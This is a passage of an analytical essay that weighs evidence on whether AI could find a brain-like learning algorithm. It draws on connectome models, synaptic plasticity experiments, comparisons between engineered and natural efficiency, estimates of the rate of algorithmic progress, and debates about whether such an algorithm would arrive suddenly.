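This is impressive but of limited help in finding a learning algorithm. The researchers already knew what the circuit was for, whereas nobody can specify the task of the human cortex so precisely. They also set the unknown numbers by backpropagation rather than by whatever process sets them in a fly. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring alone to predict that six other cell types help flies see shapes, which experimenters can now test.

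### Running a whole fly brain

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024) describes a much broader and cruder model, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

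When the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the wiring to the cells that extend the fly's feeding tube. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and which ones the fly needs to extend the tube. According to Schons, it also reproduced a grooming response. But most of the virtual brain stayed inactive, and the model did not fly, court, sing or learn.

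Flies learn, and their learning circuit may be the best example of how mapping could help reveal a learning algorithm. In a region called the mushroom body, about 2,000 neurons on each side represent smells. If dopamine arrives while a smell is present, it weakens the active synapses onto cells that drive approach or avoidance. The wiring diagram shows which dopamine neurons reach which synapses, so it fits the learning rule well. However, researchers found the rule mainly through genetics and behavioural experiments, and associating a smell with a shock is much simpler than learning algebra.

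### A connection rule in mouse cortex

Using the paired data from MICrONS, Zhuokun Ding and colleagues (2025) found that excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex are more likely to connect if they respond to similar visual features. This held within and between layers and visual areas, including for feedback connections. Distance alone doesn't explain the result, because the researchers compared connected pairs with pairs whose fibres came close enough to connect but didn't.

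They then trained artificial networks with feedback on a simple classification task, and similar connections appeared. Removing connections between similar units hurt performance more than removing random ones. The rule therefore seems useful, but it is a poor clue to how the cortex learns, because ordinary training by gradient descent produces this pattern, and so would synapses that strengthen when both neurons are active together.

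### Watching synapses change

Experiments on living synapses give more direct evidence about the learning rule because they show what happened just before a synapse changed. Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025) summarises an experiment by William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama, who trained mice on a movement task and repeatedly imaged the same synapses in the motor cortex. Neurons there have basal dendrites around the cell body and apical dendrites that reach towards the brain's surface.

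| Part of the neuron | What predicted a stronger synapse | Effect of stopping the neuron from firing |
|---|---|---|
| Apical dendrites | Activity at the same time as neighbouring synapses | None on strengthening |
| Basal dendrites | Activity at the same time as the neuron's own spikes | Less strengthening |

A single neuron therefore follows at least two rules. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* suggests that AI designers could likewise give one unit several rules. This is possible, but the researchers don't yet know what a neuron gains from having more than one. Both rules use information available near the synapse, as any biological theory of credit assignment requires, but neither explains how the synaptic changes combine to produce a better movement.

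The hippocampus has a learning rule that looks more relevant to sample efficiency. In the traditional picture, a synapse strengthens after the neurons on both sides have repeatedly fired within milliseconds of each other. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* (2023) describes a process in which a single long electrical event in a neuron's dendrites strengthens inputs that were active within seconds before or after it. A rat or mouse can use this to form a memory of a place in one visit. This is good evidence that brains can store an experience after a single exposure, but engineers can already do that by saving the experience to a file, and extracting a general rule from it is harder.

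Researchers have also tested whether the synapses that change during learning hold the memory. *Miniaturized Technologies for Enhancement of Motor Plasticity* describes an experiment in which mice learned to run on a rotating rod. The experimenters had engineered recently strengthened synapses to shrink under blue light. When they switched on the light, the mice lost the skill and soon fell off.

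Learning also changes inhibitory synapses, which make neurons less likely to fire. *Learning reorganizes dendritic and stabilizes axon initial segment inhibitory synapses* (2026) followed these synapses in the mouse hippocampus for two weeks. After the mice learned to fear a signal, the inhibitory synapses on dendrites reorganized, while those near the point where spikes begin became more stable. A complete account of the brain's learning rule would have to cover these changes too. Each experiment so far has followed only a small sample of the synapses involved.

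### The worm and the microprocessor

Sceptics often argue that a complete map may not help much with billions of neurons, because it hasn't been enough to explain the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302. Models now reproduce particular behaviours such as crawling, but forty years after the first map, nobody can fully explain what the worm does.

Schons replies that researchers lack good enough recordings of the worm's neurons. The best recordings cover about half the neurons when the worm is immobilised, and less than a third when it can crawl, because its head swings and its body twists too fast for software to follow. He is probably right that this explains much of the delay, but he thereby concedes that wiring alone doesn't determine behaviour. In any case, the worm is a poor test of premise 3 because it learns only simple things and has no cortex. Even a perfect model of it might contain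 nothing like the algorithm Byrnes has in mind.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording studied the 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, used in early home computers and games consoles. Hobbyists had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate every transistor while the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. This gave them the equivalent of a perfect connectome and a perfect recording, far more complete data than anyone has for a worm.

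Then they applied standard methods from neuroscience. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that only *Donkey Kong* needed. These transistors carried out basic operations such as addition and had no special connection with the game, though a neuroscientist might have called them the *Donkey Kong* transistors. Other transistors switched in step with the brightness of the screen, but this was equally uninformative. The methods revealed many patterns but not how the chip processes information.

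A brain may be easier to study than a chip in some ways. Many of its neurons do similar jobs, so a pattern across a population of them may be more informative than the behaviour of one transistor. The fly vision model also succeeded by combining a map with a specific idea of what the circuit does, which the chip analyses deliberately left out. Still, the chip experiment is strong evidence that we shouldn't expect data alone to produce understanding.

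Byrnes can accept this, because he expects the data to become useful after people understand in broad outline how the brain works things out. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that they will then have a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 detailed papers, where they can look up the brain's tricks if they get stuck. Similarly, an engineer who knows about binary addition could find the adders in the 6502's wiring fairly quickly, using the same data that had produced misleading results with the standard methods.

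The dopamine recordings of the 1990s are a precedent from neuroscience. Researchers could make sense of them because computer scientists had already invented a matching algorithm, so the recordings confirmed an existing idea. A backlog of papers would speed up the work after someone finds the principle, but it gives little reason to expect that anyone will find it soon.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

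Jonas and Kording's simulated chip ran its games even though their methods had not explained how it worked. Someone might likewise copy a brain without learning its algorithm. Zanichelli and colleagues call such a copy an emulation if it reproduces the brain's internal workings, at some chosen level of detail, as well as its behaviour. An LLM trained on a person's diary might imitate their style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event the diary omits. An emulation of that person would remember the event if the person did, and if not, it would lack the memory for the same reason.

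An emulation that learned would need the right rules for changing its synapses. Its makers would not have to know why those rules work, but they would have to measure them, because a connectome doesn't contain them. In the largest attempt at emulation so far, in 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. They also lacked a detailed map of the wiring and had to guess it from a scan far too coarse to show single cells.

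A copy also wouldn't satisfy premise 6. Schons estimates that running a human brain with very simple model neurons would take about 20,000 current graphics chips, mostly because of the memory required. A data centre with 100,000 chips could run five copies. To run thousands or millions, someone would have to understand the copy well enough to leave most of it out.

Copying a brain will probably be slow as well. Schons's optimistic date for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts that AI will speed this up dramatically, because much of the work is handling tissue. Byrnes expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years" from 2025. If he is right, someone will most likely have to work out the algorithm from incomplete maps and recordings.

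## Does engineering usually match biology's efficiency?

Aircraft, solar panels and cameras do things that animals and plants already did, so they are a rough guide to how engineering compares with evolution. Engineers have usually matched what nature does long before matching its efficiency, and on some measures their machines are still a thousand times behind. Today's learning algorithms may well be much worse than the brain's too, which supports premise 3. But if such gaps often last for a century, people may not find the better algorithm soon, which weakens premise 5.

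### Birds and aircraft

One measure of efficient flight is the energy it takes to carry one kilogram one kilometre. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* compares two animals with nine machines. Its middle estimate for the wandering albatross is that one joule carries 2.2 kilograms one metre:

1,000 m ÷ 2.2 kg·m/J ≈ 450 J per kilogram-kilometre

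| Flyer | Energy per kilogram-kilometre | Energy per kilometre, whole flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 450 J | 4,200 J |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1,600 J | 480 million J |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft | 3,100 J | 300,000 J |
| Monarch butterfly | 4,800 J | 3 J |
| Wright Flyer (1903) | 24,000 J | 7.7 million J |

Per kilogram, the albatross is two to eight times as efficient as the 747, which is the most efficient of the machines and also beats the butterfly. If weight is ignored, the butterfly is by far the most efficient, because it weighs only about half a gram. If speed matters most, the 747 is clearly the best, since it cruises at about 900 kilometres an hour, more than ten times an albatross's usual speed.

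The Wright Flyer used about fifty times as much energy per kilogram-kilometre as an albatross. The 747-400, which entered service in 1989, used about four times as much as the bird.

The albatross's efficiency isn't a physical limit, either. Its wings are not the best shape for long-distance travel, according to the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*. The underlying study, *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, compared 1,139 living species with a range of possible wing shapes. Birds that hover or dive had nearly the best shapes for doing so, but birds that soar over the sea did not have the most energy-efficient ones.

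Aeroplane wings can also be more efficient than birds' wings when the wings are compared on their own. *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* cites wind-tunnel tests on the wings of eight species, from swifts to hawks. The birds' wings produced less lift for their drag than aeroplane wings do, partly because air flows differently over small wings.

### Sunlight, muscles and eyes

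Solar panels are much better than crops at capturing sunlight. Crops typically store about 1% of the solar energy that reaches them. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, points out that ordinary panels capture 15% to 20% and the record is 47%. Panels can't beat crops by more than about 100 times on this measure, because nothing can capture more than 100% of the energy that reaches it. The reader was replying to a suggestion that panels might one day beat nature by several orders of magnitude.

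Plants do better than solar panels if we measure how quickly each collects the energy used to build it. Christiano estimated that the fastest-growing water plants take about half a day, while a solar farm takes about 4,000 days. But he converted the farm's price into energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, and that price includes wages and profits. If we count only the energy used in manufacturing, a modern panel takes about a year.

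For muscles and motors, a natural measure is mechanical work per joule. Muscle turns 20% to 25% of the energy it gets from food into work. An electric motor turns about 90% of its electricity into work, but a power station has to generate that electricity. With a gas-fired station that is 50% efficient, the total is:

0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

That is still about twice as good as muscle, but a whole arm is harder to beat. By Christiano's figures, a human arm weighs 4 kilograms and can lift 20, while a common industrial robot arm weighs 20 kilograms and lifts 5. Relative to its weight, the human arm lifts twenty times as much. It also heals after an injury and gets stronger with use, neither of which these measures include.

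Eyes and cameras have no single obvious measure. Christiano combined power use, speed and precision. A good camera sensor from 2003 used about ten times as much power as an eye, with a tenth of its resolution in time and a hundredth of its precision:

10 × 10 × 100 = 10,000

He reduced this to between 1,000 and 10,000, because the usual figures for the eye describe the sharp centre of vision and most of what we see is blurrier. Some other measures would favour cameras instead, since high-speed cameras can take thousands of pictures a second and infrared cameras detect light that no human eye can.

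### Better parts in slower robots

Running robots show most clearly that good parts don't guarantee an efficient whole. Samuel Burden and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Science Robotics* in 2024, dividing running into five subsystems: power, frame, actuation (muscles or motors), sensing and control. Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots* quotes their conclusion that engineered parts match or beat biological ones "with few exceptions". Yet animals were much better runners. They were more agile, had longer range and coped better with rough conditions.

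In University of Washington's *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), Burden concludes that animals' advantage over robots must come from how the parts fit together. His co-author Jayaram found this "kind of upsetting" after two centuries of intense engineering, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024).

If brains are like legs in this respect, AI researchers could already have every component of the brain's algorithm and still get poor results. But engineers can test a change to a program far more cheaply than a change to a robot, so combining the components may be easier in software.

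### How Cotra used these comparisons

Cotra's Bio Anchors report (*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, 2020) estimated how much more compute an artificial system would use than a brain, drawing partly on comparisons by Christiano. He found that human inventions typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture.

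Cotra treated running a model as similar to operating a machine, and training one as similar to manufacturing it. This was one reason she multiplied lifetime compute by 1,000 but brain compute by only 10. Her other reasons for the larger factor included the fact that GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading. For running compute, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains that she also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power. For example, she judged DeepMind's StarCraft program to be about as impressive as a honeybee.

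The kidney shows how uncertain the underlying numbers are. Christiano calculated that a dialysis machine uses about 170 watts, averaged over the week, and guessed from a kidney's weight that it uses about half a watt:

170 W ÷ 0.5 W = 340

But kidneys use an unusual amount of energy for their weight, around 8% of a resting body's total, or six to seven watts. Using this figure instead of the guess reduces the gap by an order of magnitude, to a factor of about 25.

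The manufacturing figure is even weaker. Christiano estimated the energy needed to make a dialysis machine by dividing its cost per patient, about $1,000, by five cents per kilowatt-hour. The result, 20,000 kilowatt-hours, is 100,000 times the roughly 0.2 kilowatt-hours needed to grow a kidney. He lowered this ratio to about 10,000 because the machine's price includes licensing and other costs that have little to do with energy.

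In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* highlighted a more basic objection from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. He puts Cotra's estimate from such comparisons at about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 300, give or take a factor of ten. He argues that most of the comparisons, such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels, have nothing to do with how good learning algorithms were in 2020. They would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although algorithms change a great deal in that time.

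He is right about kidneys and leaves. Christiano also compared the brain with a V100. He estimated that chips had been improving about tenfold every five years, so that comparison would have changed enormously over time. It measures energy per operation, which depends on hardware. None of the comparisons measures how many operations a learning algorithm needs, which is what Cotra was trying to estimate.

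There is also an economic reason not to apply an average gap to AI. Engineers work hardest to reduce the costs that matter to their customers. A week of dialysis uses about 25 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few dollars, while the treatment costs hundreds, so manufacturers have little reason to save electricity. Fuel is one of an airline's largest expenses, and aircraft have come within a factor of ten of the albatross's efficiency. Compute is a major expense for AI companies, so aircraft are probably a better guide than dialysis machines to how hard these companies will try to reduce it.

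### Kokotajlo's argument from flight

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses aircraft to answer people who think AI must be far off because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. He argues that evolution would have made the brain that way even if a much simpler design could do the same job.

Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long, would be as intelligent as a person. Engineers can build such a network, but evolution couldn't easily have used it. A brain that large would need ten times the energy and make birth and movement harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give an animal many more chances to die. Natural selection already acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can produce intricate ways to save energy and time without any extra testing.

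Kokotajlo thinks this is roughly what happened with flight. He and an assistant collected figures for engines' power per kilogram. The first aeroplanes flew at about the time engines matched bird muscle on this measure, although nobody yet understood how birds soared or steered so well. He concludes that the Wright brothers were first because of their ingenuity, but that flight came in that decade because engines had become powerful enough for their weight. With engines a hundred times more powerful for their weight, even a very crude design would have flown.

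He therefore asks anyone who points to an impressive property of the brain to show both that AI needs it and that engineers won't soon find a way to provide it. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, but aeroplanes are still useful. Similarly, an AI that needs far more data than a child to learn may still be able to do the work that child will do as an adult. He accepts that data efficiency could pass his test, because work such as running a company or leading an army offers few examples to learn from.

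A powerful engine was not enough to achieve flight. Nine days before the Wrights flew, Samuel Langley's Aerodrome crashed into the Potomac River, although its engine was more than four times as powerful as theirs for a similar weight. *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms* recounts how the Wrights studied birds, helped develop simple models of lift, and tested gliders and wings before building a powered machine. They copied the principle of the wing but left out feathers and flapping. Byrnes hopes to do the same with the cortex by keeping its algorithm and leaving out its spikes.

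Kokotajlo's argument is a good reply to people who infer from the brain's efficiency that human-level AI is far off, but it doesn't support premise 6 and may weaken it. An aeroplane only has to fly at an acceptable cost, whereas the number of agents a data centre can run depends on how efficient they are. The Wright Flyer used fifty times as much energy as an albatross. If engineers build AI that is similarly inefficient compared with the brain, it will work, but a data centre will run only a fiftieth as many agents as it could at brain-level efficiency.

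### Copying nature or finding another way

| Machine and measure | Method | When it matched nature |
|---|---|---|
| Engines: work from fuel, compared with muscle | Different: hot gas or steam pushes a piston | 1897, 185 years after Newcomen's steam engine |
| Solar cells: share of sunlight captured, compared with crops | Different: semiconductors | Clearly by 1954, 71 years after the first selenium panels |
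| Aircraft: energy per kilogram-kilometre | Partly copied: wings, without flapping | Passed the monarch butterfly by the 1940s; still behind the albatross |
| Digital cameras: speed and precision for their power use | Partly copied: a lens and a light-sensitive surface | Not by 2008, 33 years after the first one |
| Dialysis machines: energy to clean blood | Partly copied: filtering through a membrane | Not by 2020, 77 years after the first one |
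| Running robots: agility, range and robustness | Partly copied: legs | Not by 2024, about 40 years after the first ones |

Engineers clearly matched nature in two of the six cases. Both times they used a different mechanism from nature's and took more than seventy years. They are still behind in the cases where their machines look most like the natural version. People may copy nature when they can't think of anything better, so this pattern doesn't show that copying makes machines worse. Copying can also help late in a technology's development. In 2019, 116 years after the first powered flight, Airbus' *The albatross is inspiring tomorrow's aircraft wings* described a test aircraft with hinged wing-tips that move freely in gusts, an idea taken from how an albatross locks and unlocks its shoulder.

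The waiting times depend heavily on which machine counts as the first. Bell Labs' 1954 silicon solar cell, the first practical one, captured about 6% of sunlight, so if the count starts there, solar cells beat crops immediately. The start of deep learning is just as hard to date, since it could be the artificial neuron of 1943 or the image network of 2012.

Six cases are also very few, and people chose them because they already knew that both a natural and an artificial version existed. AI Impacts selected its flyers informally and considers its results weak evidence, partly because evolution didn't select only for efficient flight and engineers didn't design only for it. Kokotajlo also calls flight weak evidence and would like someone to study more cases.

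*Moore's Law*, from an archive of Astral Codex Ten, objects that the mechanisms are too different for these comparisons to help. Cars don't have leg muscles, it argues, and telescopes outperform eyes by so much that comparing them is pointless, so there is no reason to expect an AI algorithm to be anywhere near as efficient as the brain's. This goes a little too far, because birds and aircraft obey the same aerodynamics and ended up within a factor of ten of each other per kilogram. But nobody knows of a similar law that would keep two learning algorithms close in efficiency. All six comparisons are about moving, sensing, filtering or converting energy, not about how much experience a learner needs.

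## Would brain-level efficiency arrive in small steps or in one jump?

Aircraft took 86 years to go from fifty times an albatross's energy use to about four times. AI could also approach the brain's efficiency gradually, but much faster. On the central estimate of brain compute, most Claude models released in 2026 used up to a hundred times as much compute as a human upbringing. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by the same factor every year, the time to close such a gap is:

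years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly factor)

| Yearly factor | Years to close a 100-fold gap | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

On this gradual view, ordinary improvements would bring algorithms to the brain's level of efficiency within a few years, without anyone having to discover the brain's own algorithm. There might be no noticeable jump in the year it happened. Whether this is plausible depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and estimates of that rate differ enormously.

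### Estimates from 1.3 to 60 times a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. It also estimates how much of the improvement came from extra training compute and how much from better software. According to Epoch AI, the training compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. An earlier study led by Ho, covering 2012 to 2023, found a factor of about three.

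*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher figure of 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025. But the figure depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers probably used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any good model released after those two looks like a huge advance in efficiency.

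Direct experiments give lower figures. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed to match the 2019 baseline by a factor of 12, and the newest design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, newer text and designs cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about fifteenfold over the six years. These runs used less than a millionth of a frontier model's compute, so they miss most of what Patel and Han think is the main benefit of better designs, which is to make enormous runs possible at all by keeping large networks stable and within the memory of their chips.

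Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives the lowest figure, which covers only the core learning algorithm. Byrnes accepts that the transformer, along with choosing the right settings for it, was a big advance, but he thinks other changes to the core algorithm have raised efficiency by less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a two- or threefold gain to "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), less than 1.5-fold to five smaller changes, and perhaps another twofold to everything else. He wrote the essay quickly and has never trained an LLM.

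### Data, distillation and scale

Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

The factors are guesses, but they show how someone could measure a large fall in cost even if the learning algorithm improved only fivefold in seven years.

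Better data is more like a better upbringing than a better brain. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also attributes most of the progress to data, though he sees signs that real algorithmic advances, including reinforcement learning and a new method for updating weights, are becoming more important. Data improvements may also run out sooner than algorithmic ones. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from filtering a fixed archive are limited.

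Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Byrnes thinks it explains most of a different trend, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to *run* a model of a given quality. That trend matters a great deal for premise 6. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation doesn't much reduce the compute needed to create a new ability.

The third complication is scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed recent improvements from small networks one at a time and measured how much extra compute the networks then needed. Everything they tested, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as they used more compute. Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the savings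 are:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (a better balance of weights and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This estimate could be far off, because the networks had at most 29 million weights and small errors in the measured trend grow over such a long extrapolation. If it is roughly right, much of what looks like steady invention came from using a few old ideas on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, but would have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer.

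Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this distorts companies' own figures much, because he expects them to compare each year's methods with the previous year's. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, so the new methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 3.3. At the company's 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the new ones, a factor of 2.5, which is not drastically lower.

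| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it covers | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16 to 60 | Cheapest model at each level of capability | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | Test scores of leading models | 3.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Design changes, extrapolated to large runs | 9.3 |
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Designs and data, in small models | 15 |
| Byrnes | 1.3 | The core learning algorithm since 2018, transformer excluded | 26 |

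Anthropic's own account supports the upper part of the table. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish made a similar point about recent gains and added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If it does, published methods would understate what the best companies can do.

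Anthropic and Byrnes disagree less than it seems, because Anthropic is describing everything that makes a model more capable, including the reinforcement learning that follows text prediction. For example, Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, at 137 compared with 149. Byrnes regards changes like reinforcement learning as important but leaves them out of his tenfold figure because they are hard to express as a saving in compute.

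The gradual view depends only on efficiency gains continuing, whether they come from data or from the learning rule. A sixfold yearly gain is therefore a reasonable guide to the next year or two. Extrapolating to a thousandfold gain is riskier, because past progress may include only one or two ideas as important as the transformer, and nobody can predict when the next one will come.

### Cotra's forecast and the room that remains

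Cotra's 2020 report shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. She assumed that the compute needed for a given ability would halve every two or three years. At that rate, a thousandfold saving would take about ten halvings, or twenty to thirty years. In a 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander judged that many of her assumptions had held up well but that her central date, around 2050, was much too late. He attributed most of the error to algorithmic progress being faster than she assumed.

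AI could also keep becoming more efficient after it reaches the brain's level. Forethought, the research organisation where Davidson works, has estimated that software could improve by another six to sixteen orders of magnitude before it neared its limits. At sixfold a year, that would take between eight and twenty-one years. The estimate is speculative because it concerns algorithms that nobody has written. But even at the low end, AI could pass the brain's efficiency partway through a long series of improvements.

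### Byrnes's case for a jump

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a "seemingly irrelevant" brain-like algorithm to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. The upper figure is three years' work for ten people, or about five weeks for three hundred.

One of Byrnes's reasons for expecting a jump is that a brain-like learner would not be useful early on in the way an LLM is. An LLM can imitate the people who wrote its training text, so even a mediocre one can draft a letter. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself. It would look like a toy until it could do that well, and he thinks the algorithm would be nearly complete by then.

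He also expects experiments to be quick. If training takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, as his 2025 essay implies, then on a thousand H100s at 40% of their rated speed:

2 × 10²² FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s) = 50,000 s ≈ 14 hours

A team could try an idea overnight if the training divides well among the chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a month on a hundred times as many chips.

Byrnes sees the history of LLMs as modest support for this. He contrasts two views of machine learning. The first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, is that people soon get close to the best efficiency possible with a given method, data and hardware. The second is that orders of magnitude of improvement remain to be found, through many thousands of person-years of work. If core improvements since the transformer add up to less than tenfold, the first view looks closer to the truth, and a new method would reach most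 of its potential soon after someone found it.

However, he admits that one case is weak evidence and that image recognition might give a different result. It does seem to, since Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to match the 2012 image network fell 44-fold by 2019.

Byrnes asks people who expect a slow transition to name the bottleneck. On his assumptions, none of the obvious candidates would cause a long delay, because the core idea is simple, training takes hours or days, virtual worlds and online material supply the experience, and the chips already exist. Tuning the code would take some work, but he estimates that tuning a crude first version might make it about twenty times more efficient in total.

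### What Greenblatt and Christiano would reply

The bottleneck could be compute for experiments. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI miscalculated how to divide compute between more weights and more data, and nobody corrected the error until 2022. Byrnes himself suggests that this took so long partly because finding the error required many very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an important idea may look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. If a brain-like algorithm needs a full human lifetime of compute, 10²⁴ FLOP, one trial would occupy those thousand H100s for a month. Ten trials, each depending on the last, would take most of a year however clever the researchers were.

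Greenblatt replies that the first version of a new method is usually much worse than later ones. If the first working version needed a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes expects, training it would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $35 million at the rental price used earlier, and running one agent would take about a thousand gaming cards. A university department could not afford the training, but a large AI company easily could, and it would have good reason to pay if smaller tests looked promising. The company could then see the new kind of intelligence working in a few expensive agents while its engineers reduced the compute it needed. If they reduced it tenfold a year, they would need three years to get an agent running on one card. Greenblatt's own prediction, of more than a year, is more cautious.

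Christiano replies that, given the incentives, people will probably be making money from slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable kind. In its strongest form, this argument also applies to Byrnes's toy-like early learner. If that learner could not yet write a good letter but learned a simple game or a small language from far less experience than existing methods need, and its lead grew with each larger test, companies that spend billions of dollars on research would notice and invest in it.

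These replies make a jump from obscurity to superintelligence look unlikely if the algorithm needs at least as much compute as a brain uses in a lifetime. They are weaker against the version Byrnes proposes, in which training takes so little compute that a small group could go through all the intermediate stages before anyone else took an interest. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much compute the brain uses, and Byrnes's estimate is at the low end.

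### A new method would compete with strong models

A brain-like algorithm would not arrive in a world without capable AI. Claude helped Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct, and GPT-6 Astra has learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people. The size of a jump is the new method's advantage over the best methods at the time:

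jump = advantage today ÷ (yearly factor)^years until discovery

If an algorithm 1,000 times more efficient than today's exists and ordinary methods improve sixfold a year, finding it now would bring the whole thousandfold gain at once. In two years, ordinary methods would have improved 36-fold, so finding it then would bring a gain of about 28-fold (1,000 ÷ 36). After four years, ordinary methods would have overtaken it.

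The calculation assumes that ordinary progress closes the same gap, but Byrnes doubts that it will. He had written that LLMs would plateau before reaching AGI. Although he said in 2026 that "plateau" was the wrong word, he still describes the brain's learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" (Byrnes 2026, *My AGI safety research*). If he is right, LLMs could keep improving at many things while a large gap remained in others, such as learning on the job for years, and a new method could close that gap suddenly.

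Strong existing models would reduce how much a jump changed the world, but they may also make it harder to see coming. An early brain-like learner would have to be very good before anyone preferred it to an LLM, so it might stay "seemingly irrelevant" for longer than it would have in 2015.

### AI systems may find it first

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at about 75% of the difficult programming needed to serve models to users. In September, *Research acceleration: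 The view inside OpenAI* (2026) set a goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the same report, people still choose the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and those choices are a large part of finding a new learning algorithm.

The effect on the pace of progress is disputed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

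METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half, because Anthropic also had more compute for experiments. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to help much.

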